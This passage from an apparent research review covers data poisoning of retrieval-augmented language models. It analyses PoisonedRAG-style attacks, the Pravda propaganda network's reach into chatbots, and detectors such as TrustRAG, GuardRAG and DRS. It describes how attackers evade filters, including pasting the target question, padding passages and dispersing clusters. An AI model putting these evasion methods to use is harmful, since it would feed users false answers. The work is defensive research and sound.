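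*f*(*q*) · *f*(*q* + *p*) ≈ *f*(*q*) · *f*(*q*) = ‖*f*(*q*)‖²,

which is almost the same as if the attacker had planted the question alone. If ‖*f*(*q*)‖² is 1 and the best honest passage scores 0.6, the planted passage ranks first whatever *p* contains. The honest passages in these medical collections often had embeddings far from those of the questions, so they were easy to outrank.

These success rates measure retrieval only. If a question about drug doses retrieved invented personal details, a language model might well ignore them.

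Xian and colleagues' assumption about access is also doubtful for PubMed. They argue that an attacker could potentially insert text because the database is publicly accessible, but public access doesn't include permission to add text. An attacker would normally have to publish a paper to do that, and an abstract that began with a copied exam question would look odd to an editor. The assumption is more realistic for a hospital collection that takes in patients' messages.

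The argument about strangers mostly doesn't apply to a collection that only trusted staff can edit. Such a collection also receives fewer passages, so its editors have time to check corrections before the system indexes them. But an attacker who gets in, perhaps through a stolen account, may still need only one fluent passage.

### The Pravda network

Chatbots with web search retrieve documents from the open web, where anyone can publish. The best-documented case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt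 AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the nonprofit's researchers suggest that the network is trying to influence AI models, but they call this only a "potential intent".

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the most widely cited test. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims spread by a Moscow-based news network, asking about each one in three ways, which produced 450 answers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no useful response in 18%. The AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces the full text.

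The 33% figure means that NewsGuard counted about 151 of the 450 answers as misinformation, not that the network's pages caused them. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's false stories, and chatbots sometimes cited those stories while debunking them. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, however, so the links may understate the network's influence. A third of the prompts were deliberate attempts to produce misinformation, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it urged caution.

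The links are still good evidence of retrieval. In an audit that NewsGuard published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February. Two weeks is too short for a developer to train and release a new model, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article through a search.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's findings. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times in each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the Pravda network in 34 answers, almost all from Copilot, and used those links to support a false claim in four. Of the 34 answers, 14 were to NewsGuard's own prompts and 20 were to prompts about very specific claims in Pravda stories. No answers to the prompts about widely debunked claims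 cited the network.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to *data voids*, topics on which reputable sources have published so little that a search returns mainly unreliable pages. They present this as an alternative explanation to deliberate manipulation, but in a retrieval system the two overlap. An attacker who invents a story creates a topic that no honest source has covered, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. There are then no honest pages to compete with the invented ones for the top ranks, and a vote among the retrieved passages would go to the attacker. Their results are more reassuring about everyday use, since a user would meet such a page only by asking a narrow question about a poorly covered topic.

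More recent tests suggest that data voids are still a serious weakness. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage and counted contested claims as well as false ones, so these figures don't show that chatbots have become worse since the 5% result in 2025.

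In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them. Ordinary questions may produce fewer citations. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that when the German broadcaster NDR asked chatbots 30 questions, the chatbots named the Pravda network as a source only twice.

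Researchers disagree about how well an operator can block this material. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), recommends blocking the offending domains when the chatbot searches. Sadeghi and Blachez had already argued that the network keeps adding new domains and that the same claims appear on the sites it copies from. The material can also reach chatbots through more trusted sites: DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda pages as sources. Blocking domains can therefore reduce the problem, but the operator has to keep the blocklist up to date and can't rely on it alone.

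Evidence that the network has influenced models through training is much weaker. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. By November 2025, the archive contained about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab couldn't test whether models had memorised these pages, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

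The same model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A page's presence in the archive therefore doesn't show that a model has learned from it. DFRLab cites the 250-document study as a reason for concern, but that study did not test whether propaganda could change a model's answers on subjects that honest sources also cover.

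## Whether outlier tests work on document embeddings

A passage's embedding is a list of numbers, like a classifier's representation of an image, so a defender can apply the statistics behind spectral signatures and activation clustering to a document collection with few changes. However, an image classifier computes its representations after training on the poison, and Tran and colleagues argued that this training amplifies the trigger. Developers normally train a retriever's encoder before the attacker writes anything, so no training on the poison has separated the planted passages from the legitimate ones.

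The attacker has to place poisoned passages near a question in embedding space. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) plots the embeddings of 100 questions with their top clean and poisoned passages, and reports that the poisoned ones often lie close to the questions. A detector that uses only embeddings may therefore miss poisoned passages or flag relevant clean ones.

### Two in a million or five out of five

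Five PoisonedRAG passages make up only about two in a million passages in the Natural Questions collection, but they can fill the top five search results. The table compares a detector that screens the whole collection with one that screens only the top five results.

| | Screening the whole collection | Screening the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 0.00019% | Up to 100% |
| Cost of a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) | 26,815 honest passages discarded | At least one passage lost on 4.9% of clean questions |
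| Distance needed for guaranteed separation | About 1,800 standard deviations | No guarantee if no honest passages remain |

If a detector with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% screened the whole collection and caught all five planted passages, only one in 5,364 of the passages it discarded would be planted. A person would need about 450 hours to check the discarded passages at a minute each. To discard no more legitimate passages than planted ones, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.0002%.

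Screening only the top five passages does much less harm. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean passages and its errors are independent, it keeps all five for 0.99⁵ = 95.1% of clean questions. For the other 4.9%, the model can often answer from the passages that remain. But if the attacker targets only one question in 10,000, the detector raises about 490 false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable if the filter just drops the flagged passages, but not if an employee has to investigate each alarm.

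The distance in the table comes from putting ε = 5/2,681,473 into Tran and colleagues' condition for spectral signatures. Document embeddings can't be that far apart. Many retrievers scale every embedding to length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, measured how far apart honest passages lie when a retriever fetches them for the same question. With BGE-large, an encoder that produces 1,024 numbers per passage, the average distance was 0.877. Passages on different subjects should be further apart still. The variance in an average direction is then at least about

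0.877² / (2 × 1,024) = 0.00038,

which is a standard deviation of 0.019. The largest possible distance, 2, is therefore only about 100 standard deviations.

Spectral signatures can work at smaller distances than the condition requires. But five planted passages would add at most about 2% to the variance in an average direction, far too little to turn the direction of greatest variance towards the poison.

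A defender could narrow the search by fetching 100 passages for a question. If five of them are planted, ε is 5% and the required distance falls to 11 standard deviations, which is at least possible. But 100 passages are too few to estimate how an embedding's 1,024 numbers normally vary together, and the defender has to know the question first.

The opposite problem arises when most or all of the retrieved passages are planted. An outlier is a point that lies far from most of the others. If four of the five retrieved passages are planted, the outlier is the genuine one, and a filter that removes it helps the attacker. If all five are planted, the filter has no genuine passage to compare them with.

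*RAGSentinel* (2026) openly states its assumption that most retrieved passages are clean. The defence adds each retrieved passage to the question in turn and measures how the passage shifts the internal state of a separate encoder. It treats passages whose shifts lie far from the centre as poison. In the paper's illustration, two of ten passages are planted and both stand out. If six were planted, the centre would probably lie among them.

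A defender can avoid relying on a majority by learning from trusted data what clean examples look like. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) examined outlier filters for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. With 30% of the data poisoned, an attacker who could also influence the filter raised the error rate to 40%, while the upper bound on the error rate was 7% for a filter fitted independently of the poison.

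### Measuring passages against clean ones

The simplest outlier score is a passage's distance from the centre of the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) includes one in an exploratory comparison of detectors:

*d*(*x*) = 1 − cos(*e*ₓ, *ē*),

where *e*ₓ is the passage's embedding and *ē* is the average embedding of the collection. In a varied collection, this is likely to measure mainly how unusual the subject is. An honest page about an obscure sport could easily score higher than a planted one about a famous company. Unusual words have the same weakness as a signal. *Semantic Chameleon* gives the example of "bypass" and "injection", which are rare in general collections but common in collections about computer security.

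Xian and colleagues, who attacked medical collections by joining planted text to copied questions, proposed a more refined test. The defender starts with clean documents related to the questions that need protection, and finds the directions *v*ᵢ in which their embeddings vary and the variance λᵢ in each. A new document with embedding *f*(*x*) then gets the score

*s*(*x*) = Σᵢ [(*f*(*x*) − μ) · *v*ᵢ]² / λᵢ,

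where μ is the mean of the clean embeddings. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a shift as large if clean documents rarely shift that way.

Suppose the clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A document 0.05 from the mean scores (0.05/0.1)² = 0.25 if it deviates in the first direction and (0.05/0.01)² = 25 if it deviates in the second. Dividing by the variance has the same effect as SPECTRE's whitening, but SPECTRE had to estimate the clean variances from data that contained poison.

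The division makes the score unstable when λᵢ is close to zero, so Xian and colleagues replace each variance with

(1 − β)λᵢ + βλ̄,

where λ̄ is the average variance and β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to move towards it. They set the detection threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean documents' own scores. They report near-perfect detection of their own attack in almost all set-ups, and the test also filtered out more than 95% of the PoisonedRAG passages. Neither attack was designed to keep the score low.

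Their explanation is that clean documents tend to be nearly perpendicular to the question, while the poison points towards it because it contains the question. Their measurements support this only in part. With the Contriever retriever, the angle between questions and clean results averaged about 70°. With MedCPT, a medical retriever, the averages were between 41° and 53°, far from perpendicular. The test may still work with MedCPT because it uses the measured variances and doesn't require a right angle.

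At this threshold, the test should also flag about 5% of clean documents that resemble those in the reference set. At that rate, it would flag around 100,000 of the roughly two million PubMed abstracts in the sample. The rate could be higher for abstracts on other subjects, because the reference documents all relate to the protected questions. The operator must also choose those questions in advance, and the attacker may target different ones.

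Xian and three other researchers developed a related test, Directional Relative Shift (DRS), in the unpublished 2025 manuscript *Understanding Data Poisoning Attacks for RAG*. As Kumar and Sahaym describe it, DRS measures how far a document shifts along the directions in which clean embeddings vary least, which are those with the smallest λᵢ in the formula above. This is almost the reverse of spectral signatures, which keeps only the direction with the largest λᵢ. The assumption behind DRS is that an effective attack has to move the embedding in a way that clean documents don't.

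The smallest variances are also the hardest to estimate. Kumar and Sahaym first fitted DRS on 199 clean documents, using an encoder with 384 dimensions. With so few documents, at least 186 directions show no variance, so almost any new document looks extreme along them. DRS flagged 94.5% of the clean medical documents, although the target false positive rate was 1%. When they used as many clean documents as the method specifies, the rate was 3.5%.

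The published procedure also uses the same clean documents to define the directions and to set the threshold, which is the 99th percentile of their scores. Those directions have low variance in that sample partly by chance, so new clean documents will tend to score higher, and the real false positive rate may exceed 1%.

No refinement of the variances helps against a fluent falsehood, such as the passage that names Berlin as the capital of France.

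### Screening documents before anyone asks

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, describe a further limit of tests on newly uploaded documents, for filters that see neither the users' questions nor the documents' sources. They began with their own earlier filter, which blocks *hubs*, documents that a retriever would fetch for very many questions. The filter rejects a new document if it would reach the top results for too many of a fixed set of sample questions.

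An attacker who targets only one question doesn't need a hub. In a collection of 100,000 documents, Pathak and Sharma planted ten passages around each target question. The filter checked each passage separately and admitted nearly all of them, because each was relevant to few of the sample questions. The planted passages took almost all of the top ten places. In a full test, the language model Qwen2.5-7B repeated the attacker's claim for 88% of the targets, compared with 0% without the planted passages. The passages in that test were ordinary fluent text, and a perplexity filter flagged none of them.

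Pathak and Sharma then tried to detect the ten passages as a group. A test for batches of very similar documents caught every tightly packed group, but the attacker could spread the passages out a little and still get them retrieved. A second test checked whether new documents served the same sample questions, but the attacker still held an average of 4.5 of the ten places undetected. Allowing a false positive rate of up to 10% did not reduce this number, which fell to zero only when the defence flagged every honest single-topic batch of documents.

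They explain the failure with an inequality. Let *A* be the probability distribution of the attacker's batches and *B* that of honest batches, as they appear to the filter. For any filter that uses only the new embeddings and the sample questions,

detection rate − FPR ≤ TV(*A*, *B*).

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that *A* and *B* assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

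Suppose a filter can distinguish only three patterns of upload, which occur in 50%, 30% and 20% of honest batches and in 45%, 30% and 25% of attacks. Flagging the third pattern catches 25% of attacks and 20% of honest batches. The difference of five percentage points is the total variation distance, and no rule can achieve a larger one. A filter that flags 1% of honest batches could therefore catch at most 6% of attacks.

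The inequality is a standard result, and it limits a filter severely only if the two distributions nearly coincide. Pathak and Sharma tested whether they do by training a classifier on thousands of batches, using every measurement they thought such a filter could make. The classifier distinguished attacks from naturally occurring batches, including niche topics, with an AUROC of 1.00, but its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when the honest batches were at the same kinds of location as the attacks. When they set the threshold for an FPR of 1% on a stream that included such honest batches, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks.

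Pathak and Sharma made the location-matched batches by moving the embeddings of groups of real, related documents to places that the first filter would admit. A company that uploads its first ten documents about a new product might produce a similar batch, but the experiment doesn't show how often that happens. Pathak and Sharma also treat the classifier's result as a ceiling on what any filter could achieve. However, one classifier's result only shows the minimum amount by which two distributions differ. A better classifier might separate them, so the evidence for a near-total overlap is experimental rather than a proof.

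The bound doesn't apply to a defender who can see what users ask. Legitimate new documents about a popular product soon appear in results for many questions, while passages planted for one question are retrieved almost only for that one. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that flags a question if recently added documents dominate its results and appear for hardly any other questions. In a test with 300 attacked questions and 300 legitimate uploads, it detected every attack at a false positive rate of 1%.

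The attacks in that test did not try to avoid the new detector. An attacker could plant passages slowly until they no longer count as recent, target questions that many people ask, or send fake questions to create apparent demand. A genuine upload that interests only one customer would also look like an attack. The detector needs a record of recent questions, so some users may read the false answer before it raises an alarm.

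### Passages that are too much alike

After a user asks a question, a defender can compare the retrieved passages with one another. TrustRAG, a multi-stage defence from 2025, first groups them using *k*-means clustering, the algorithm that activation clustering applies to each class of images. Activation clustering usually works with thousands of examples and often treats the smaller group as suspect. TrustRAG has only a handful of passages, and the poisoned ones may form the larger group, so it checks whether the passages within a group are suspiciously alike. It uses two fixed thresholds, 0.88 and 0.25, and its released code compares both embeddings and wording.

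The filter flags passages that lie unusually close together, whereas an outlier test usually flags points far from the rest. This makes sense against PoisonedRAG because the attacker writes five passages that give the same false answer to the same question. The filter can therefore work even when poisoned passages outnumber honest ones.

If all of the top five passages are planted, though, the filter may remove everything. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's first stage on PoisonedRAG's released passages, it left the language model with no passages for 84 of 100 questions. This keeps the false answer from reaching the model, but it also lets the attacker block the honest documents. TrustRAG's later stages can draw on the model's own knowledge, which may help with well-known facts but not with a company's internal files.

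RAGDefender, another 2025 defence, first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted from the sizes of the clusters, the distinctive words the passages share, and how concentrated their embeddings are. It then removes that many passages, choosing the ones closest together. Like TrustRAG, it assumes that planted passages resemble one another more than legitimate ones do. Its estimate adds another source of error, since too low a number leaves planted passages in the results and too high a number removes legitimate ones.

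Jiao and colleagues checked the assumption directly in *GuardRAG*. In 896 of 900 cases, covering three attacks and three sets of questions, the planted passages were closer to one another on average than to the honest ones. Their defence works as follows:

1. Fetch ten passages instead of five, and keep only one copy of any near-duplicates.
2. Find the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, and sort these distances.
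3. Take the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive distances as the clustering threshold. If the result is above a preset limit of about 0.70, don't form any clusters.
4. Join passages into clusters, merging the closest first and stopping at the threshold.
5. Score every cluster of at least three passages, and delete the one with the highest score.

The score is

relevance × log(*n* + 1) / spread,

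where *n* is the number of passages, relevance is the cosine similarity between the question and the cluster's centre, and spread is the average distance from that centre. Large, tight and highly relevant clusters are the most suspicious.

In one example, the question is what title the footballer Peter Schmeichel won in a 1992 vote. Five planted passages give the answer as "World's Best Defender", and a genuine one gives it as "World's Best Goalkeeper". The planted passages have nearest-neighbour distances between 0.32 and 0.36, and the next distance up is 0.61. The threshold of 0.49 falls between them. The five planted passages form one cluster, which GuardRAG deletes, and the model then answers correctly.

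With GuardRAG in place and five PoisonedRAG passages per question, the average attack success rate (ASR) across six language models was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, GuardRAG reduced the ASR from 80% to 2% for Llama 2 and from 40% to zero for GPT-4o. It also removed between 3% and 10% of the unpoisoned passages.

Jiao and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to break up the cluster. In the first, the attacker split the five passages into groups of three and two with different content, and the ASR was still only 6%. GuardRAG deletes at most one cluster per question, yet it removed 99% of the planted passages, so the two groups probably still merged in most cases. In the second attack, the attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used feedback from the defence to choose five that were less alike. The ASR rose to 23%, and GuardRAG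 removed only 72% of the planted passages. An attacker with more candidates might do better.

GuardRAG can also delete genuine passages because they agree with each other. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to unattacked results, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and GuardRAG discarded 35.6% of the genuine text. In another example, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Four genuine passages gave Lehigh County and five planted ones gave Montgomery County. All nine concerned the same town, so they formed a single cluster, which GuardRAG deleted, leaving only an apartment listing. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training, but it could not have done so for a fact it had never learned.

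RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG do the opposite and rely on passages that agree with each other, which isn't safe in general either. Single-passage attacks such as CorruptRAG are a particular problem for the clustering defences. One planted passage can't form a cluster of three, so GuardRAG won't delete it. Three genuine passages that contradict it, however, may be close enough to form a cluster that GuardRAG does delete.

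### Signals from the answering model

RevPRAG (2025) looks for poisoning in the language model's activations as it answers, instead of in the passage embeddings. Activation clustering also uses the activations of the model that the attacker wants to mislead. But in RevPRAG's case the language model hasn't trained on the poison, so it hasn't learned a trigger. RevPRAG therefore works only if the model's activations differ when it answers from planted text rather than genuine text.

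With this approach, the defender can compare the model's activations with those from other questions, so the method doesn't need most of the results in each set to be clean. It works only if planted text has a similar effect across questions.

*When Context Bites* (2026) uses a related signal, attention, which determines how much the model draws on each part of its input as it writes. Its detector, D-SCAN, trains a linear classifier on measurements of how attention is spread over individual tokens and whole documents, and can also identify the poisoned passage. The experiments replace two of the five retrieved passages with PoisonedRAG text and use questions that require several documents to answer.

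A classifier trained this way may learn how PoisonedRAG text affects attention, rather than how false information affects it in general. An honest passage could have a similar effect if it is the only one that answers the question. For example, a press release might be the only passage that names a new chief executive. Like TRACE, D-SCAN needs access to the model's internals.

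## Whether retrieval defences have been measured properly

Other defences' results, like D-SCAN's, may depend on features typical of PoisonedRAG text, because researchers have tested most retrieval defences on such passages or close imitations. Published tests also tend to report how far the attack success rate (ASR) falls and little else. Two preprints from October 2026 re-tested several defences and found that some good results depend on details of the planted passages or on how the testers counted successes.

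### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues covers 13 attacks, seven defences and 15 sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from the top five passages, and the same model judged whether the answer matched the correct one or the attacker's. Two of the defences were RobustRAG, which votes among separate answers, and TrustRAG, which removes passages that are too much alike and then lets the model draw on its own knowledge. The other five were:

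- Paraphrasing, which rewords the question before retrieval.
- InstructRAG, which asks the model to explain how the passages support its answer and to ignore them if they don't help.
- AstuteRAG, which has the model write down what it already knows and merge that with the passages.
- A perplexity filter, which removes passages that another language model finds surprising.
- A norm filter, which removes passages whose embeddings are unusually long vectors.

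The table shows the ASR on Natural Questions for three attacks. In the jamming attack, the planted passages contain instructions for the model to refuse. The last column gives accuracy under the Phantom attack, which failed to get its passages into the top five of the undefended system. This column therefore gives a rough idea of how much each defence lowers accuracy when there is no poison.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Jamming | Accuracy under Phantom |
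|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 89% | 85% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 96% | 88% | 69% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 53% | 7% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 59% | 8% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 25% | 53% | 84% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 90% | 85% | 96% |
| Norm filter | 61% | 90% | 85% | 96% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 1% | 82% |

TrustRAG kept the ASR at 6% or less against all 13 attacks on this set of questions. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG stopped most jamming but did much less against false answers. RobustRAG worked well against two other jamming attacks, where the ASR was 11%, but not against direct instructions to refuse. The two filters had almost no effect. This was a weak test of the norm filter, because the retriever ranked passages by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so attackers gained nothing by making the vectors longer.

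TrustRAG's 3% against CorruptRAG is less impressive than it looks. CorruptRAG is meant to work with one planted passage, but the benchmark seems to have used about five per question, and TrustRAG can spot several similar passages more easily than one. Zhang, Xin and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.86 for the retrieval of these passages. F1 combines the share of the top five that the attacker planted with the share of planted passages that reached the top five, so it can't exceed 0.33 with one planted passage.

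TrustRAG also reduced accuracy. In many settings, it was much less accurate than an ordinary system not under attack, mostly by more than 20%. In the logs, TrustRAG's first stage often removed all five passages even when none was poisoned. Accuracy fell most on collections to which the researchers had added correct passages. These additions may exaggerate the problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them and each one opens with the target question, as PoisonedRAG passages do. Real documents that agree would probably look less alike.

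In their August 2026 survey, Tran, Dang and colleagues sort defences by where or when they act: in the retriever, in a second ranking of its results, in the language model, or after a bad answer has appeared. They note that tests usually measure answers by accuracy, F1 and attack success rate, and retrieval by precision and recall. None of these measures the share of honest passages that a filter throws away. They also call for tests on more varied questions, different retriever settings and collections that change over time.

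### A question at the head of every passage

PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question, followed by a full stop, at the start of each planted passage. The released data file contains the same passages without the question. Two teams that both test on "PoisonedRAG" may therefore be using different text. Few legitimate passages contain a user's exact question, so a filter can detect the passages that include it even if it cannot recognise false claims.

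Kumar and Sahaym examined the poison in 21 published evaluations of retrieval defences.

| Poison used in the test | Evaluations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the target question | 8 | TrustRAG, RAGDefender, RAGOrigin, the 2025 benchmark |
| No question, but unusual length or repeated text | 5 | RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, D-SCAN |
| Made in some other way | 2 | GMTP, ZKIP |
| Impossible to determine from what was published | 6 | RAGuard, RevPRAG, DRS |

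The planted passages in D-SCAN's test were mostly 119 to 162 words long, while every honest passage had exactly 100 words. Counting words would have separated the two with an AUROC of 0.999. D-SCAN may therefore have relied on length, though the test doesn't show whether it did. The length difference matters less for RobustRAG, whose guarantee holds however the attacker words the passages.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations give no false-positive rate for the threshold in use, and only one reports a ranking measure such as AUROC. Most papers on image defences have a similar gap, since they don't discuss how a defence affects a network without a backdoor.

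To find out how much the question matters, Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from each of PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. In their collection of about 24,000 documents, 93% of the shortened passages still reached the top ten for their target question. The table shows how several defences did before and after the deletion. Each cell gives the share of planted passages that the defence missed, then its FPR.

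| Defence | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 76.3% / 6.1% |
| DRS | 85.4% / 15.4% | 93.0% / 16.4% |
| Contradiction check from ReliabilityRAG | 93.5% / 45.8% | 86.6% / 38.8% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | 17.2% / 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% / 14.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% |
| Search for the question itself | 0% / 2.5% | 88.2% / 2.3% |

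Without a question pasted at the front of the passage, RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, the largest drop among the real defences. This RAGuard is a 2025 filter by Cheng and colleagues, unrelated to the RAGuard system that contains ZKIP. It splits each passage in half and compares how predictable the two halves are to a language model. It also measures how similar the passage is to the user's question. It flags the passage if any of its three tests gives a value in the most extreme 2.5% for honest text. A pasted question probably affects both measurements, by making the first half unlike the second and by bringing the passage closer to the user's question.

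The last row of the table shows a crude detector that mainly checks whether a passage contains the target question. It did better than every real defence on the original passages. A near-perfect score on poison of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a filter can do more than check for the question.

The contradiction check did badly in both versions, but the test was unfair. Half the candidate passages were planted, whereas the proof behind ReliabilityRAG assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of them.

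TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost much less than RAGuard when the question was deleted from the planted passages. Kumar and Sahaym confirmed this using the released code of both defences. From ten candidate passages per question, five of them planted, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the planted passages when they contained the question and 98.0% when they did not. RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%. Both defences look for passages that resemble one another, and PoisonedRAG's five passages still do without the question. GuardRAG, which also looks for groups of similar passages, did worse when an attacker chose passages that were less alike.

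A detector with a low miss rate can also flag many honest passages. On a collection of financial documents, TrustRAG's first stage missed only 0.9% of the poisoned passages but wrongly flagged 66.5% of the honest ones. Kumar and Sahaym argue that researchers should compare detectors at the same false positive rate, because a filter that blocks nearly everything will also block the poison.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

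Even at a false positive rate of 5%, RAGuard missed 79.6% of the planted passages that did not contain the question. Changing its threshold would not have helped, because its scores no longer separated these passages from legitimate ones well enough.

The padding experiment on medical passages shows a different kind of failure. The AUROC stayed high while the detector missed nearly all the poison. The detector was Kumar and Sahaym's own, a small neural network trained on poison much shorter than the clean text, and it had learned to treat shortness as a sign of poison.

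Suppose such a detector gives clean passages scores between 0.001 and 0.02, gives short planted passages about 0.99, and flags anything above 0.5. The attacker then pads the planted passages, and their scores drop to between 0.01 and 0.3. Most of them still score higher than the clean passages, so the AUROC stays high, but the detector flags none of them because they all score below 0.5.

This kind of failure is partly repairable. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained the neural network detector without information about length, its miss rate on the padded passages fell to 2.6% and its AUROC rose to 0.999. A model built from decision trees missed none of them even with the length information. But when they removed the question as well as matching the length, the neural network's AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance, and the decision trees did little better, so no choice of threshold can help.

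An easy test can't show whether a threshold is well chosen. If every planted passage scores close to 1 and every genuine one close to 0, thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give the same decisions. Kumar and Sahaym compared three rules for setting the threshold on 26 combinations of collection and attack. In 12 of them, all three rules gave identical decisions.

The measured performance of a perplexity filter can depend heavily on the collection. On Natural Questions, a filter based on GPT-2 missed every PoisonedRAG passage, with or without the question. On the medical collection, where Kumar and Sahaym generated the poison from a template, it missed only 6.2%. Padding that poison with clean sentences raised the miss rate to 36.1%, but shuffling the words in the padding lowered it to zero.

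Perplexity is calculated from an average over the whole passage. If an attacker adds 160 words of ordinary prose to a planted passage of 40 words, the padding makes up four-fifths of the words being averaged. Fluent padding makes the passage look normal and shuffled padding makes it look strange, though the false claim is the same in both. Another difficulty, Zhang, Xin and colleagues suggest, is that honest text in a large collection comes from many kinds of source and varies so much in perplexity that no threshold works well for all of it.

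Kumar and Sahaym's study also has limits. It used four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with 40 test questions for each, and only one retriever. They wrote the poison for three of the collections. They ran released code only for TrustRAG and RAGDefender, and re-implemented the other defences. Re-implementations can mislead, as their first version of DRS did because it was fitted on too few documents. The RAGuard result is good evidence that a filter built to its published description depends heavily on the question, but the original might behave somewhat differently.

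They also tried to predict which tests would be too easy from two figures: how often the poison contains the question, and how much its length differs from that of honest text. These figures predicted fairly well which collections produced near-perfect scores, but they predicted results for individual defences poorly, pointing in the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases.

### Answers that a defence prevents and answers that it introduces

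Dahal and Xiong examined the final answers instead of the filters' decisions. For each question, they saved four answers from the same model: with honest passages and with poisoned ones, each with and without the defence. Comparing the two answers from poisoned passages shows what the defence changed. If it prevents the attacker's answer on a share *P* of questions and introduces it on a share *J*, the net reduction is

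*N* = *P* − *J*.

Measuring the attack success rate before and after a defence gives *N* but does not show *P* or *J*. The answers from honest passages show whether the defence also causes errors when there is no attack.

The PoisonedRAG attack was tested on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B as the main model and five retrieved passages. With one planted passage per question, TrustRAG prevented the attacker's answer on 20 HotpotQA questions but introduced it on 20 others, so the number of questions with the attacker's answer stayed at 60. The keyword version of RobustRAG prevented it on 15 and introduced it on 15 others.

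These counts come from text matching. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of answers that TrustRAG had changed and found that 16 of the 20 preventions were genuine, but only six of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14 introductions, TrustRAG's answer mentioned the false claim in order to question or reject it.

They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the number of answers out of 100 that contain the claim, and the second is the number the judge classed as endorsing it. The warning is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to be careful about unreliable evidence.

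| Defence | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 35 | 96 / 77 | 64 / 42 | 92 / 59 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60 / 34 | 91 / 58 | 42 / 20 | 82 / 47 |
| Warning | 72 / 61 | 94 / 76 | 70 / 55 | 92 / 65 |
| TrustRAG | 60 / 11 | 32 / 9 | 46 / 7 | 14 / 2 |

On HotpotQA with one planted passage, TrustRAG reduced the attacker's successes from 35 to 11 by the judge's count but had no effect by text matching. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, RobustRAG looks slightly better than TrustRAG by text matching but much worse by the judge's count. The warning increased the attacker's successes in both one-passage tests by either measure.

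TrustRAG's answers tend to be long, with a median of about 170 words on honest passages, so they have more room to mention a claim without accepting it. Their length probably also explains why the attacker's answer appeared more often when there was no poison. On HotpotQA, the number of such answers rose from 17 to 29.

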